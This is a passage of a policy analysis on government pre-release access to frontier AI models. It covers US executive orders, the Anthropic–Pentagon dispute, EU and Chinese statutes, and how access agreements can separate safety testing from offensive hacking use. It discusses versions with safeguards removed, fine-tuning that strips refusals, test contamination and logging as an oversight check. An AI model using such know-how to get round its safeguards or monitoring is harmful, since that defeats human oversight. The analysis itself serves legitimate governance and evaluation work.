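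At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months. Thirty days is about 0.99 months, so a 30-day lead multiplies the horizon by 2^(0.99/3.6), or about 1.21. If the best public model can handle 27-hour tasks, a model one month ahead should handle tasks of just under 33 hours.

Suppose a rival state is six months behind the public frontier. The best public model's time horizon is then 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, times the rival's, so the rival's is about eight and a half hours. A government with 30 days of early access is about seven months ahead of the rival, which raises the ratio to about 3.85.

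Early access therefore adds only one month to the seven-month lead, and the other six come from having the better AI industry. The extra month matters more against a closer rival. If the rival would otherwise be only three months behind, early access raises the factor from about 1.8 to 2.2 and accounts for a quarter of the lead. It accounts for the whole lead over anyone who can buy the model on the day of its release, including allies and most companies.

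The lead can also be longer than 30 days, because the order's 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. The NSA had Mythos by April, but the public had nothing comparable from Anthropic until June, when it released Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. A two-month lead corresponds to a factor of about 1.5.

This measure leaves out a lot, including how uneven progress is. Mythos Preview was a sudden jump over Anthropic's previous best model at writing exploits, and a month of exclusive access to a model like that gives an advantage far greater than a factor of 1.21. A month of access to a minor update would give less than that factor.

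METR's tasks are also unlike much of an intelligence agency's work. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. Models do worse when a task calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Deciding which foreign network is worth the risk of getting caught, or what a stolen document means, is closer to that kind of task than to coding. Software benchmarks also don't measure whether an intruder can stay hidden from people looking for one.

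The most important omission is that the results of a month's work can outlast the month. When Anthropic reports a serious bug found by Mythos Preview, a patch takes two weeks on average. If an agency finds the same bug and tells nobody, it may stay unpatched for years. For hacking, the number of useful flaws an agency can find during its 30 days and keep secret matters more than the factor of 1.21. No public source gives the number of such flaws.

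### Trusted partners and economic advantage

Early access is also worth money to the companies that get it. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic says the program gives the most important defenders an "asymmetric advantage" over attackers, which can easily help them against competitors as well.

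The head start is most obvious among security firms. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners, but their competitors SentinelOne and Zscaler were not, although they may have been among the organisations Anthropic did not name. A security firm that has spent two months working with the best hacking model can improve its products and tell customers about it.

Government buyers could add to the effect. A supplier that has used the model on its own code has better evidence that its software is secure, and officials who have already vetted a firm as a trusted partner may find it easier to approve it for a contract. Rivals with equally good products could then lose public business because they were not on a list. This is a risk of the design, not a documented abuse.

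The risk is greater when nobody outside government knows how officials choose who gets access. In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again after the export-control suspension. These partners were all American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* notes that the Commerce Department did not specify how many partners there were or how it had selected them.

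The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 also sets no public criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation qualifies. It proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A firm that officials turned down could then cite the criteria. The government would not have to name the partners, and so would not risk helping thieves decide where to look for the model.

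Anthropic has been more open about its own choices. In June, it extended Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. It said that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. These criteria are loose, but they relate to the public benefit. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a program with three levels of access, which any qualifying security team can apply to join.

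Officials may also restrict companies' access for the government's own benefit. In the spring, the White House rejected a plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which they could have used to defend themselves. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials believed Anthropic was short of computing power and that more users could limit the government's access. Officials also had security concerns, and the June expansion went ahead after weeks of work with the government.

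State shareholdings would make such choices harder to trust. A government that owned part of an AI developer, or of a trusted partner, would profit when its decisions favoured that company. The Trump administration has already accepted a similar financial interest. In 2025 it let Nvidia resume sales of an AI chip to China on condition that the government got a cut of the revenue. An early-access agreement could address this by requiring officials to disclose any public stake in the companies concerned, and by giving the choice of partners to a body that doesn't manage the stake.

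People can also make money from knowing that a model exists. In March, Fortune revealed Mythos after Anthropic accidentally made public a draft blog post about it. Shares in seven security companies then fell by 5% to 11%, according to *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026). Investors had begun to worry about AI competition the month before, so the news may not explain the whole fall. But anyone who had known about the model a week earlier could have bet against those shares. Government testers and trusted partners regularly have such knowledge, and they may also know about an unpatched flaw in a listed company's main product. The simplest precaution is to bar everyone with access from trading in the affected companies until the information is public.

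### Does an offensive lead protect the country that has it?

The case for using early access offensively rests partly on attacks that rivals already carry out. In the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, Chinese hackers broke into American communications networks, water systems and power grids during the Biden administration, before models like Mythos existed. If China will soon have a comparable model, an American decision not to use one would leave American networks exposed, and Chinese networks would remain just as useful for launching attacks. Access to a rival's systems can give warning of an attack, and perhaps a chance to stop it. The threat of retaliation may also deter a rival from attacking.

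A lead may also help in negotiations. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the New York Times that Chinese officials recognise a gap that may favour the United States. They appear more interested in talks on AI than they have been in talks on nuclear weapons or missile defence.

Deterrence is difficult in cyber conflict, however, because a threat only deters people who know about it, and a target that learns which flaw an attacker relies on can fix it. The newspaper reports have probably made it known that the NSA has a powerful model, but the United States can't demonstrate what it could do to a particular Chinese network without risking its ability to do it. Such a vague threat may still discourage some attacks, but nobody has shown that it does.

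The lead is also short. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons". The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years, but US experts estimate that China is perhaps six months or less behind on the most advanced AI models. Private companies are building these models, and many sell them widely. A government that uses a six-month lead to break into a rival's networks will probably face an aggrieved rival with similar tools before long.

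Attacking foreign networks also does nothing to repair the large amount of vulnerable software in the United States, and it uses computing time and specialists that could do that work. The NSA did use Mythos for defence as well. But if the aim was to protect Americans, it was a poor choice to leave the country's main civilian cyber defence agency waiting two months for the model, and for the White House to hold back 70 companies partly to protect the government's own use.

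The "unilateral disarmament" argument also conflates two uses of a model. Taking Mythos away from the NSA would have stopped it from testing American defences as well as from preparing attacks, but an agreement can allow the first and forbid the second. Moreover, the argument concerns having the model at all, rather than having it before release. An agency could sign a separate contract for a version with fewer safeguards, starting on launch day. On METR's measure, the month's wait would set the agency back by a factor of about 1.21, and it would also miss whatever flaws it would have found in that time. In peacetime, that delay seems worth accepting, because it would keep the testing program out of espionage and give developers and foreign customers less reason to fear the program.

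Mythos Preview's developer never intended to release it generally. A model like that has no launch day to wait for, so the agreement would have to set its own date or condition for operational use.

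## The legal basis: voluntary agreement, government pressure and statute

Whether an agency has to respect a condition like that depends on how the government got the model. A developer that provides a model by agreement can attach terms and, at least formally, refuse access. A supplier with a government contract can also bargain, but it risks losing revenue. When a statute compels access, only the law limits how the government uses the model. The United States relies on agreements and contracts, while the European Union and China have statutory powers.

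### What Executive Order 14409 provides

An executive order is the president's instruction to the executive branch. It can't create new duties for companies unless an existing law gives the president that power. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates no such duties and tells agencies to offer developers a voluntary arrangement for sharing models early. A draft leaked to Gizmodo would have had developers share models up to 90 days before wider release. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets the period at up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model.

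The arrangement starts with a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA sets the threshold for a covered frontier model after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The Commerce Department helps to design the process through the director of NIST, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult it about the threshold. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

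Because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold, and that the public won't be able to comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards.

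The clause on access does not state what the access is for, and the words "test" and "evaluate" do not appear in it. Developers could give access to "the Federal Government", which could mean CAISI, the NSA or a military command. The clause calls the organisations that receive the model next "other trusted partners", which suggests that the government is also a trusted partner, and trusted partners get a model in order to use it. Thirty days is the maximum, with no minimum, and the order does not specify whether the government has to give up its access when the period ends.

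The order attaches conditions to the government's access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, and "intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The word "use" matters most to anyone worried about the government gaining a head start, but its meaning is unclear. It could limit what the government does with the model, for example by banning officials from running it against foreign networks. It could also limit only how the government uses the developer's intellectual property, which would protect trade secrets but not help anyone else. Either way, the order leaves officials and companies to work out the actual limits.

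Another part of the order directs CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered models where appropriate. This access is for operational use, but for defence.

The order also bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under the order, a developer can therefore release a covered model without showing it to anyone, and need not delay or change the model if officials examine it and find something alarming. But this restriction applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after the order was signed, the administration used export controls to suspend access to Mythos 5.

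The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company whose model an agency misused would have to rely on a signed agreement or some other law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order also provides no new money and leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work. Coverage could be patchy if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The briefing also warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

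### The August framework

The order left most of the terms to a framework, which officials had 60 days to design. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House met the deadline, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the finished framework with a larger group. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Nobody was allowed to scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that attended have had to work largely from memory, according to Axios.

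The White House has kept the framework private, although the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold. CBS News (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and no official text seems to have come out since. The public knows about its contents only from unnamed people who attended the briefings.

According to those people, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling industry "you know what I mean". If these accounts are right, the definition is vaguer than the order's and potentially wider, since a national security risk need not involve hacking.

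The framework excludes open models and expressly avoids restricting them after release. This makes some sense, because a month of private access matters less when anyone can download the model afterwards. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that the exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. American companies that work with open weights fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

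During the 30 days, the model is supposed to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models", without making clear whose employees. Nolan takes it to mean the developer's own staff, who could then make only limited use of their new model while officials examined it. If it means government employees, it could be the framework's most useful protection against misuse. Until the meaning is clear, outsiders can't credit the framework with restricting the agencies.

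Officials asked companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. This makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems testers find. It also gives the government a nearly finished model, which is what an operational user would want. Officials from various agencies will review the models, with no single office in charge. In September, sources told Axios that companies still didn't know who would have access to their models.

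The government has not published a list of participants. Nolan reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but it isn't clear whether they signed anything. Forlini notes that the government had already worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and that Google said it had supplied its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Meta was slower to join. In *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, Hale (2026) describes how the White House publicly urged the company in June to submit its models, as its competitors had.

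At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate pact with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls, with no announced means of enforcement. "Morally binding" was Trump's phrase. The pact mostly covers how companies supervise themselves, so it doesn't fill the gap left by the unpublished framework.

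The government has reasonable grounds for keeping the benchmark secret. A published threshold could help a rival judge how much the United States knows about AI-assisted hacking, and developers might train their models to score just below it. Publishing the rules on which officials may use a model, and for what, would not create these risks, and it would let foreign customers and smaller developers see whether a testing program is also an intelligence program.

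### NSPM-11 and the demand for models "without delay"

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI. It directs the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others with a national security role to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It replaces a memorandum President Biden issued in October 2024.

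The memorandum does not specify what the delay is measured from. One provision suggests that it is measured from public release. That provision gives agencies 120 days to change their purchasing procedures, to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. On that reading, the government wants to stop lagging behind ordinary customers and would not need models before launch. But other passages promise "technological overmatch" and a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. An agency that already had an unreleased model for assessment could cite those passages as a reason to start using it.

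The order and the memorandum do not mention each other, and neither separates testing from use. The NSA's director has duties under both. Under the order, the director sets the threshold for covered models. Under the memorandum, the director works with the heads of the Defense Department and the intelligence community on standard test methods, and with them and the Energy Department to start exchanges of data and models "for mission applications". Critics object to giving an intelligence agency this double role. Nothing in either text would prevent a model submitted for assessment from entering such an exchange, except possibly the word "use" in the order. Any limits officials have attached to that word are in the unpublished framework.

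The natural reading of the memorandum is probably that it works through procurement, so an agency would still need a contract before it used a model in its missions. That requirement offers little protection, because an agency and a developer can sign a contract at any time, including during the 30 days.

The memorandum also puts pressure on suppliers. Agencies are to ensure that no company can block, disable or substantially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

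Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, and the examples include "test and evaluation arrangements", so a testing contract is also at risk unless it gets an exception. A developer that kept refusing operational terms could lose its testing contract with the Pentagon, which would end the testing done under it. CAISI's agreements are probably safe, because the provision concerns national security systems and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

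The memorandum's rule against disabling systems responds to a real problem. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes a national security establishment that depends on models it did not design and cannot replicate. A commander who has planned an operation around a model needs to know that the supplier won't switch it off halfway through. This reasoning doesn't apply to evaluation access, where the ability to cut off an agency that breaks the terms is one of the few protections a developer has. An access agreement should state that the rule does not apply to models supplied for testing.

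### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon had already broken with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over limits on use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for defence customers allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These terms would have permitted the offensive work with Mythos that newspapers later reported.

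Even these limits were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not directly see how the department used the model, and its monitoring software for government users recorded risk scores that the company couldn't see. A developer in that position has to trust its customer and is likely to learn of a breach only from a leak or an investigation.

In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government's business. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national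 defence, to compel Anthropic to supply its models without the restrictions. The court later remarked that the department's two threats treated the company as both a danger and indispensable.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The department made its designation formal in early March. It gave its offices up to 180 days to remove the company's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

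The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It largely won in San Francisco, where the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under the procurement law at issue. The judge added that the department was free to choose another AI supplier. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other company's "black box" AI. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a supplier that criticised it in public.

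Anthropic lost in Washington, where a federal appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in the continued use of Claude. The majority also found no breach of the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The designation stands for now. It restricts both the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

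*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) sides with the Pentagon and fairly argues that the San Francisco judge gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. But the department could have dealt with that uncertainty by buying from another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the move. The designation went further by also affecting what other contractors could buy. CCIA, an industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit's ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

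### How voluntary is voluntary access?

The dispute was about operational use under a contract. There is no public evidence that the government has punished a company for refusing a test before release. Executive Order 14409 gives it no power to punish a refusal, so a developer can legally decline.

The consequences of a refusal are less clear. In court filings, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Any developer that sells to the Pentagon or its contractors now has to consider that risk before it objects to how an agency wants to use a model. It also knows that the government has halted access to a competitor's model under export law. Ropes & Gray expects the order's terms to become close to a requirement as more companies join, with informal pressure on those that stay out. The White House's public appeal to Meta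 fits that prediction.

Anthropic's experience also shows that government pressure has limits. The NSA was using Mythos Preview in April, while the Pentagon was trying to remove the company's products. In August, the San Francisco court noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in a range of sensitive settings. A developer whose model the agencies badly want can refuse some terms and still do business with them. A smaller company with a replaceable model has much less bargaining power, so the voluntary framework may be close to compulsory for it.

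### Access by statute in the European Union and China

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission two main powers over general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it require documents and other information from a model's provider. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, but only if the provider's information is not enough to judge its compliance with the Act, or if the office is investigating systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through the provider's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

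A request under either article must state its legal basis and purpose. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. The Act leaves national security to the member states, and an official who passed a model to one of their intelligence services would exceed the purpose stated in the request. These limits are much clearer than any the United States has published.

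Article 92 is a poor tool for examining a model months before launch, because the Act's duties apply mainly to models that a provider places on the European market. A developer can also release a model elsewhere and keep it out of Europe. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only on 2 August 2026, and there seems to be no public record of a compulsory evaluation so far. Nobody yet knows how thorough such an evaluation would be or whether the AI Office has the staff to do it well. Axios notes that the Act already requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, a requirement the American framework reportedly lacks.

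China checks generative AI services before they open to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Hundreds of services have completed the process. Much of the assessment concerns what a model will write, including whether it produces politically forbidden content, and it was not designed to test whether a model can break into a hardened network.

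Chinese regulators can also ask providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms. The measures require officials to keep any trade secrets they learn confidential. This protects a company from its competitors but gives it little protection from the state, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist intelligence work. The filing rules don't cover models that a developer never offers to the public in mainland China. A Chinese agency that wanted an unreleased hacking model would have other ways to get it, and the public filing system would contain no record of this.

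### Choosing a basis

Voluntary agreements have produced the deepest testing so far. In 2025, a regulator might have used a legal demand to get access to OpenAI's models, but little of the help the company gave UK AISI. Agreements can also change as quickly as the technology does. Their main weakness is that they last only as long as both sides want. A developer can withhold its next model, and a government can renegotiate an agreement's purposes, as the Trump administration did with CAISI's agreements.

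A procurement contract suits an agency that intends to use a model, because the agency can pay for reliable service and test the model in the conditions where it will run. Elected governments, rather than companies, should also make most decisions about lawful military operations. But procurement contracts are a bad basis for safety testing, especially when officials threaten to exclude a developer to get better terms. A developer that expects cooperation to lead to a dispute over military use has a reason to show the testers less.

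A statute can bind every developer equally and also limit the government. It can name the testing body and state the permitted purposes, and courts can enforce it. But a statute is slow to write and hard to correct, and a badly drafted one could force developers to hand models to the agencies that most want to use them. In the United States, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight under civilian leadership. Nolan quotes its co-sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, as arguing that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

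The best arrangement would probably combine a short statute with detailed agreements. The statute would guarantee a civilian body access to the most capable models before release for safety testing, and forbid any other use of that access. The agreements would settle technical matters such as which versions the testers get and how long they have. Until Congress passes such a statute, the administration could publish the framework's rules on use and promise in writing that refusing operational access will not count against a developer when it bids for other government work.

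## Limiting what the government receives and what it may do with it

An access agreement can forbid operational use, or it can withhold something that operational use requires, such as a model that doesn't refuse requests, a connection to outside networks or enough computing time. A prohibition doesn't hinder testing, but it depends on officials obeying it. Technical limits also constrain officials who would ignore a prohibition, but most of them make the testing somewhat worse, so the drafter has to decide how much testing to give up for each limit.

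Most of the research on these choices concerns private evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, rates the security risks of each kind of access, based on consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the RUSI project, which left out government regulators. Both papers are mainly concerned with leaks of a developer's secrets, so their advice needs adapting for a government evaluator whose colleagues hack foreign networks.

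### Permitted purpose

The stated purpose of access must be wide enough for testers to follow up a surprise, as UK AISI did when it designed a new test after its July incident. But if the purpose is vague, an agency could rely on it to use the model for more than testing. For example, a clause that let officials assess national security capabilities could cover using the model to see whether it can break into a foreign ministry's systems.

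Governments have mostly described their purpose in testing models by listing risks, such as cyberattack or biological weapons. A stricter rule could list the systems that the model may attack, such as simulated networks, computers that the testing body owns, and specific versions of programs. An official who ran the model against anything else would be in breach, whatever the reason.

Tests on real programs need extra care because a model that searches current software may find a zero-day, which an intelligence agency would want. Testers can avoid most of this problem by using old versions whose flaws the makers have already fixed. But the model may have read about those flaws in training, which would inflate its score. A few tests on current software are probably still worth running, with a rule on who is told about any flaws the model finds.

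RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary on Executive Order 14409, asks whether the government's access is "scoped to the capability being assessed, or open-ended". The public can't see whether the August framework settles this question.

### Model version and safeguards

Testers want the version that the public will get, and they want it to stay unchanged during testing so that they can repeat runs. They can't fully have both, because developers keep changing a model until launch. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change so much during a four-week evaluation that the results no longer describe the released version. An agency that wants a model for its mission also wants it nearly finished, along with every update. One compromise is to freeze a late version for the main tests, then give testers a few days with the final version to repeat some of them.

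The developer's help should also be limited to answering testers' questions about tools and settings. Testing doesn't require the developer's engineers to adapt the model to an agency's tasks, as Anthropic's staff reportedly did inside the NSA.

Whether a model has its safeguards matters more to an operational user than which exact version it is. Testers need the model both with and without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to help with a cyberattack. CAISI often receives such versions, so this risk arises routinely in its work.

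Under a narrow arrangement, the developer would switch off only the safeguards for the risk being tested. A team testing cyber risks, for example, would get a model that writes exploits but still refuses to help with pathogens. The developer could also keep its filters running but have them flag odd requests for human review instead of blocking them.

### The developer's servers or a copy of the weights

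Testers can send requests to the developer's servers, or the government can hold a copy of the weights on its own computers. The copy is the most valuable concession to an agency that wants to use the model. Once the government has it, the developer can't count requests, see who sends them or shut the model off, so it has to trust the government to keep to any limits on users, volume and time.

Testers gain less from having a copy of the model. They can run material too sensitive to send to a company, and they can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received readable frontier weights just to keep its test questions private.

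Giving the government a copy of a model's weights also creates another copy that could be stolen, and a model cannot be recalled once its weights are public. In February 2023, Meta gave its new LLaMA model to approved researchers without adequate controls, and the full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

A thief would value details of how a model was built and tested, as well as its weights. The Congressional Research Service, which warned that model details in federal systems could attract attackers, adds that companies in the American scheme may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of their own attack tests. Hurel and colleagues note that someone who learns enough about how a developer trained a model may be able to build a similar one without getting the weights, and that an attacker can learn from test results which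 weaknesses to try.

A second copy of a model gives a foreign spy service a second place to try to steal it. A classified network with no internet connection may well be safer than a company's servers, but Mythos reportedly found flaws in classified American systems within hours. If the government holds the version without safeguards, a thief who breaks in would get that version.

When a copy is unavoidable, the controls that Hurel and colleagues propose are a reasonable minimum. They include computing environments that block exports, security screening of staff, hardware keys for logging in and a contractual duty to destroy the data. But the agency holding the copy would have to apply most of these controls itself, so they protect the developer against thieves much better than they protect anyone against the agency.

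### How deep the testers can look

Access through the developer's servers can still be shallow or deep. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they match to the standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate".

At Access Level 1, testers can send requests, read the model's answers and written reasoning, use versions that don't refuse requests, and turn filters on and off. At Level 2, they can also see the probability the model assigned to each token and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose. At Level 3, they can also view and change the model's internal states and decide what the further training rewards. The developer also discloses more at each level, from basic documentation to full internal test reports.

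Probabilities help most with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. Testers who can only read answers would have to ask 10,000 times for a 63% chance of seeing it (1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63). If they can see probabilities, they can feed in the dangerous answer and multiply the probabilities of its successive tokens, which gives the answer's probability almost at once. That probability applies only to the exact wording tested, so they still have to check other wordings.

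An agency planning an operation has little use for token probabilities or internal states. Fine-tuning would be more useful, because the agency could train the model on its own tools and targets and permanently remove refusals. Testers also want fine-tuning, since it can bring out abilities that ordinary requests miss. Hurel and colleagues rate the power to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, and simple querying as one of the least risky. A drafter who wants to allow thorough testing but prevent operational use should therefore let testers see a lot of the model's workings while strictly limiting what they can change.

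The developer can do the fine-tuning itself, on data the testers supply, and delete the altered model after the test. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a more general arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run any process they choose on the system without copying its parameters.

In practice, access has been shallower. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) reported that outsiders could often only send requests and receive answers, at the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying Level 3 methods on a closed model. In November, Trask and colleagues wrote that many evaluators get direct access to weights for high-stakes tests, but that these are mostly people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. The accounts may differ mainly over who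 counts as an outsider.

### Named users and volume of use

An agreement should name people as well as agencies, because a CAISI test could involve a measurement scientist or a military hacker. If each tester has a personal account and a hardware key, a team can't share a password, and a reviewer can tell who ran each test. These controls don't reveal whether a named tester is working for someone else, so the staff need to be separated too.

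A limit on volume affects operational users more than testers. Testers usually want to know how often a model succeeds, and each additional run improves their estimate less than the last. For a model that succeeds half the time, the standard error after *n* runs is √(0.25/*n*), which is about 14 percentage points after 12 runs, 5 after 100, and 2.5 after 400. Few decisions need as much precision as 400 runs provide. An agency looking for zero-days has no such point of diminishing returns, because it can always search another program.

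The agreement should cap total computing as well as the number of runs, since one long run can do as much as many short ones. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so a very low cap would make the model look weaker than it is. Testers should be able to request more computing by giving a written reason.

### Duration and deletion

The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but developers have often allowed much less. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

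Thirty consecutive days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the American maximum is close to the European minimum. RUSI asks whether 30 days is necessary for a cyber review or "simply the period that proved negotiable". The European figure suggests that 30 days is at least a sensible length for testing, but it is also long enough for a government to find a flaw and keep it secret.

Deeper access can partly make up for less time, because token probabilities let testers reach a reliable result with fewer runs. A drafter worried about misuse should prefer shorter, deeper access, since an extra week helps an operational user far more than the probabilities do. The drafter could instead allow the full 30 days but provide the version without safeguards for only some of them.

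Access should end automatically. Hurel and colleagues list lingering access among their main risks, and they recommend using credentials that expire on their own and searching for dormant accounts.

Deletion is harder. Testers need transcripts to check their conclusions and answer the developer's objections. An operational user would want to keep the same transcripts, any exploits in them, and the harness that produced them. The usual answer is a contract requiring testers to destroy the data by a set date, but it is hard to prove that no copy survives, and people remember what they read. A sensible schedule would delete exploits first and transcripts later. Reviewers may need a sealed record for even longer, which testers could not access.

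### Private tests against developer logs

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model can fill in a secret step in the design of a nuclear weapon. If officials send the question to the developer's servers, they reveal what they consider important. The question may also end up in the training data of a later model, which would then do well on the test without having the ability. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who in 2024 found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models they examined.

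If the developer can't see the government's requests, it can't distinguish a classified test from an attempt to hack a foreign ministry. The developer's ordinary logs are the simplest check on misuse, and classified testing removes that check. *Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) criticised earlier proposals for leaving evaluators exposed, because keeping a test on the developer's servers protects the model but not the test. A government needs a way to protect its tests that doesn't also hide its own misconduct.

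The easiest option is for the developer to promise not to keep logs. Such promises have long kept private tests confidential, but they require the government to trust the company, and without logs there is no check on what the government does with the model.

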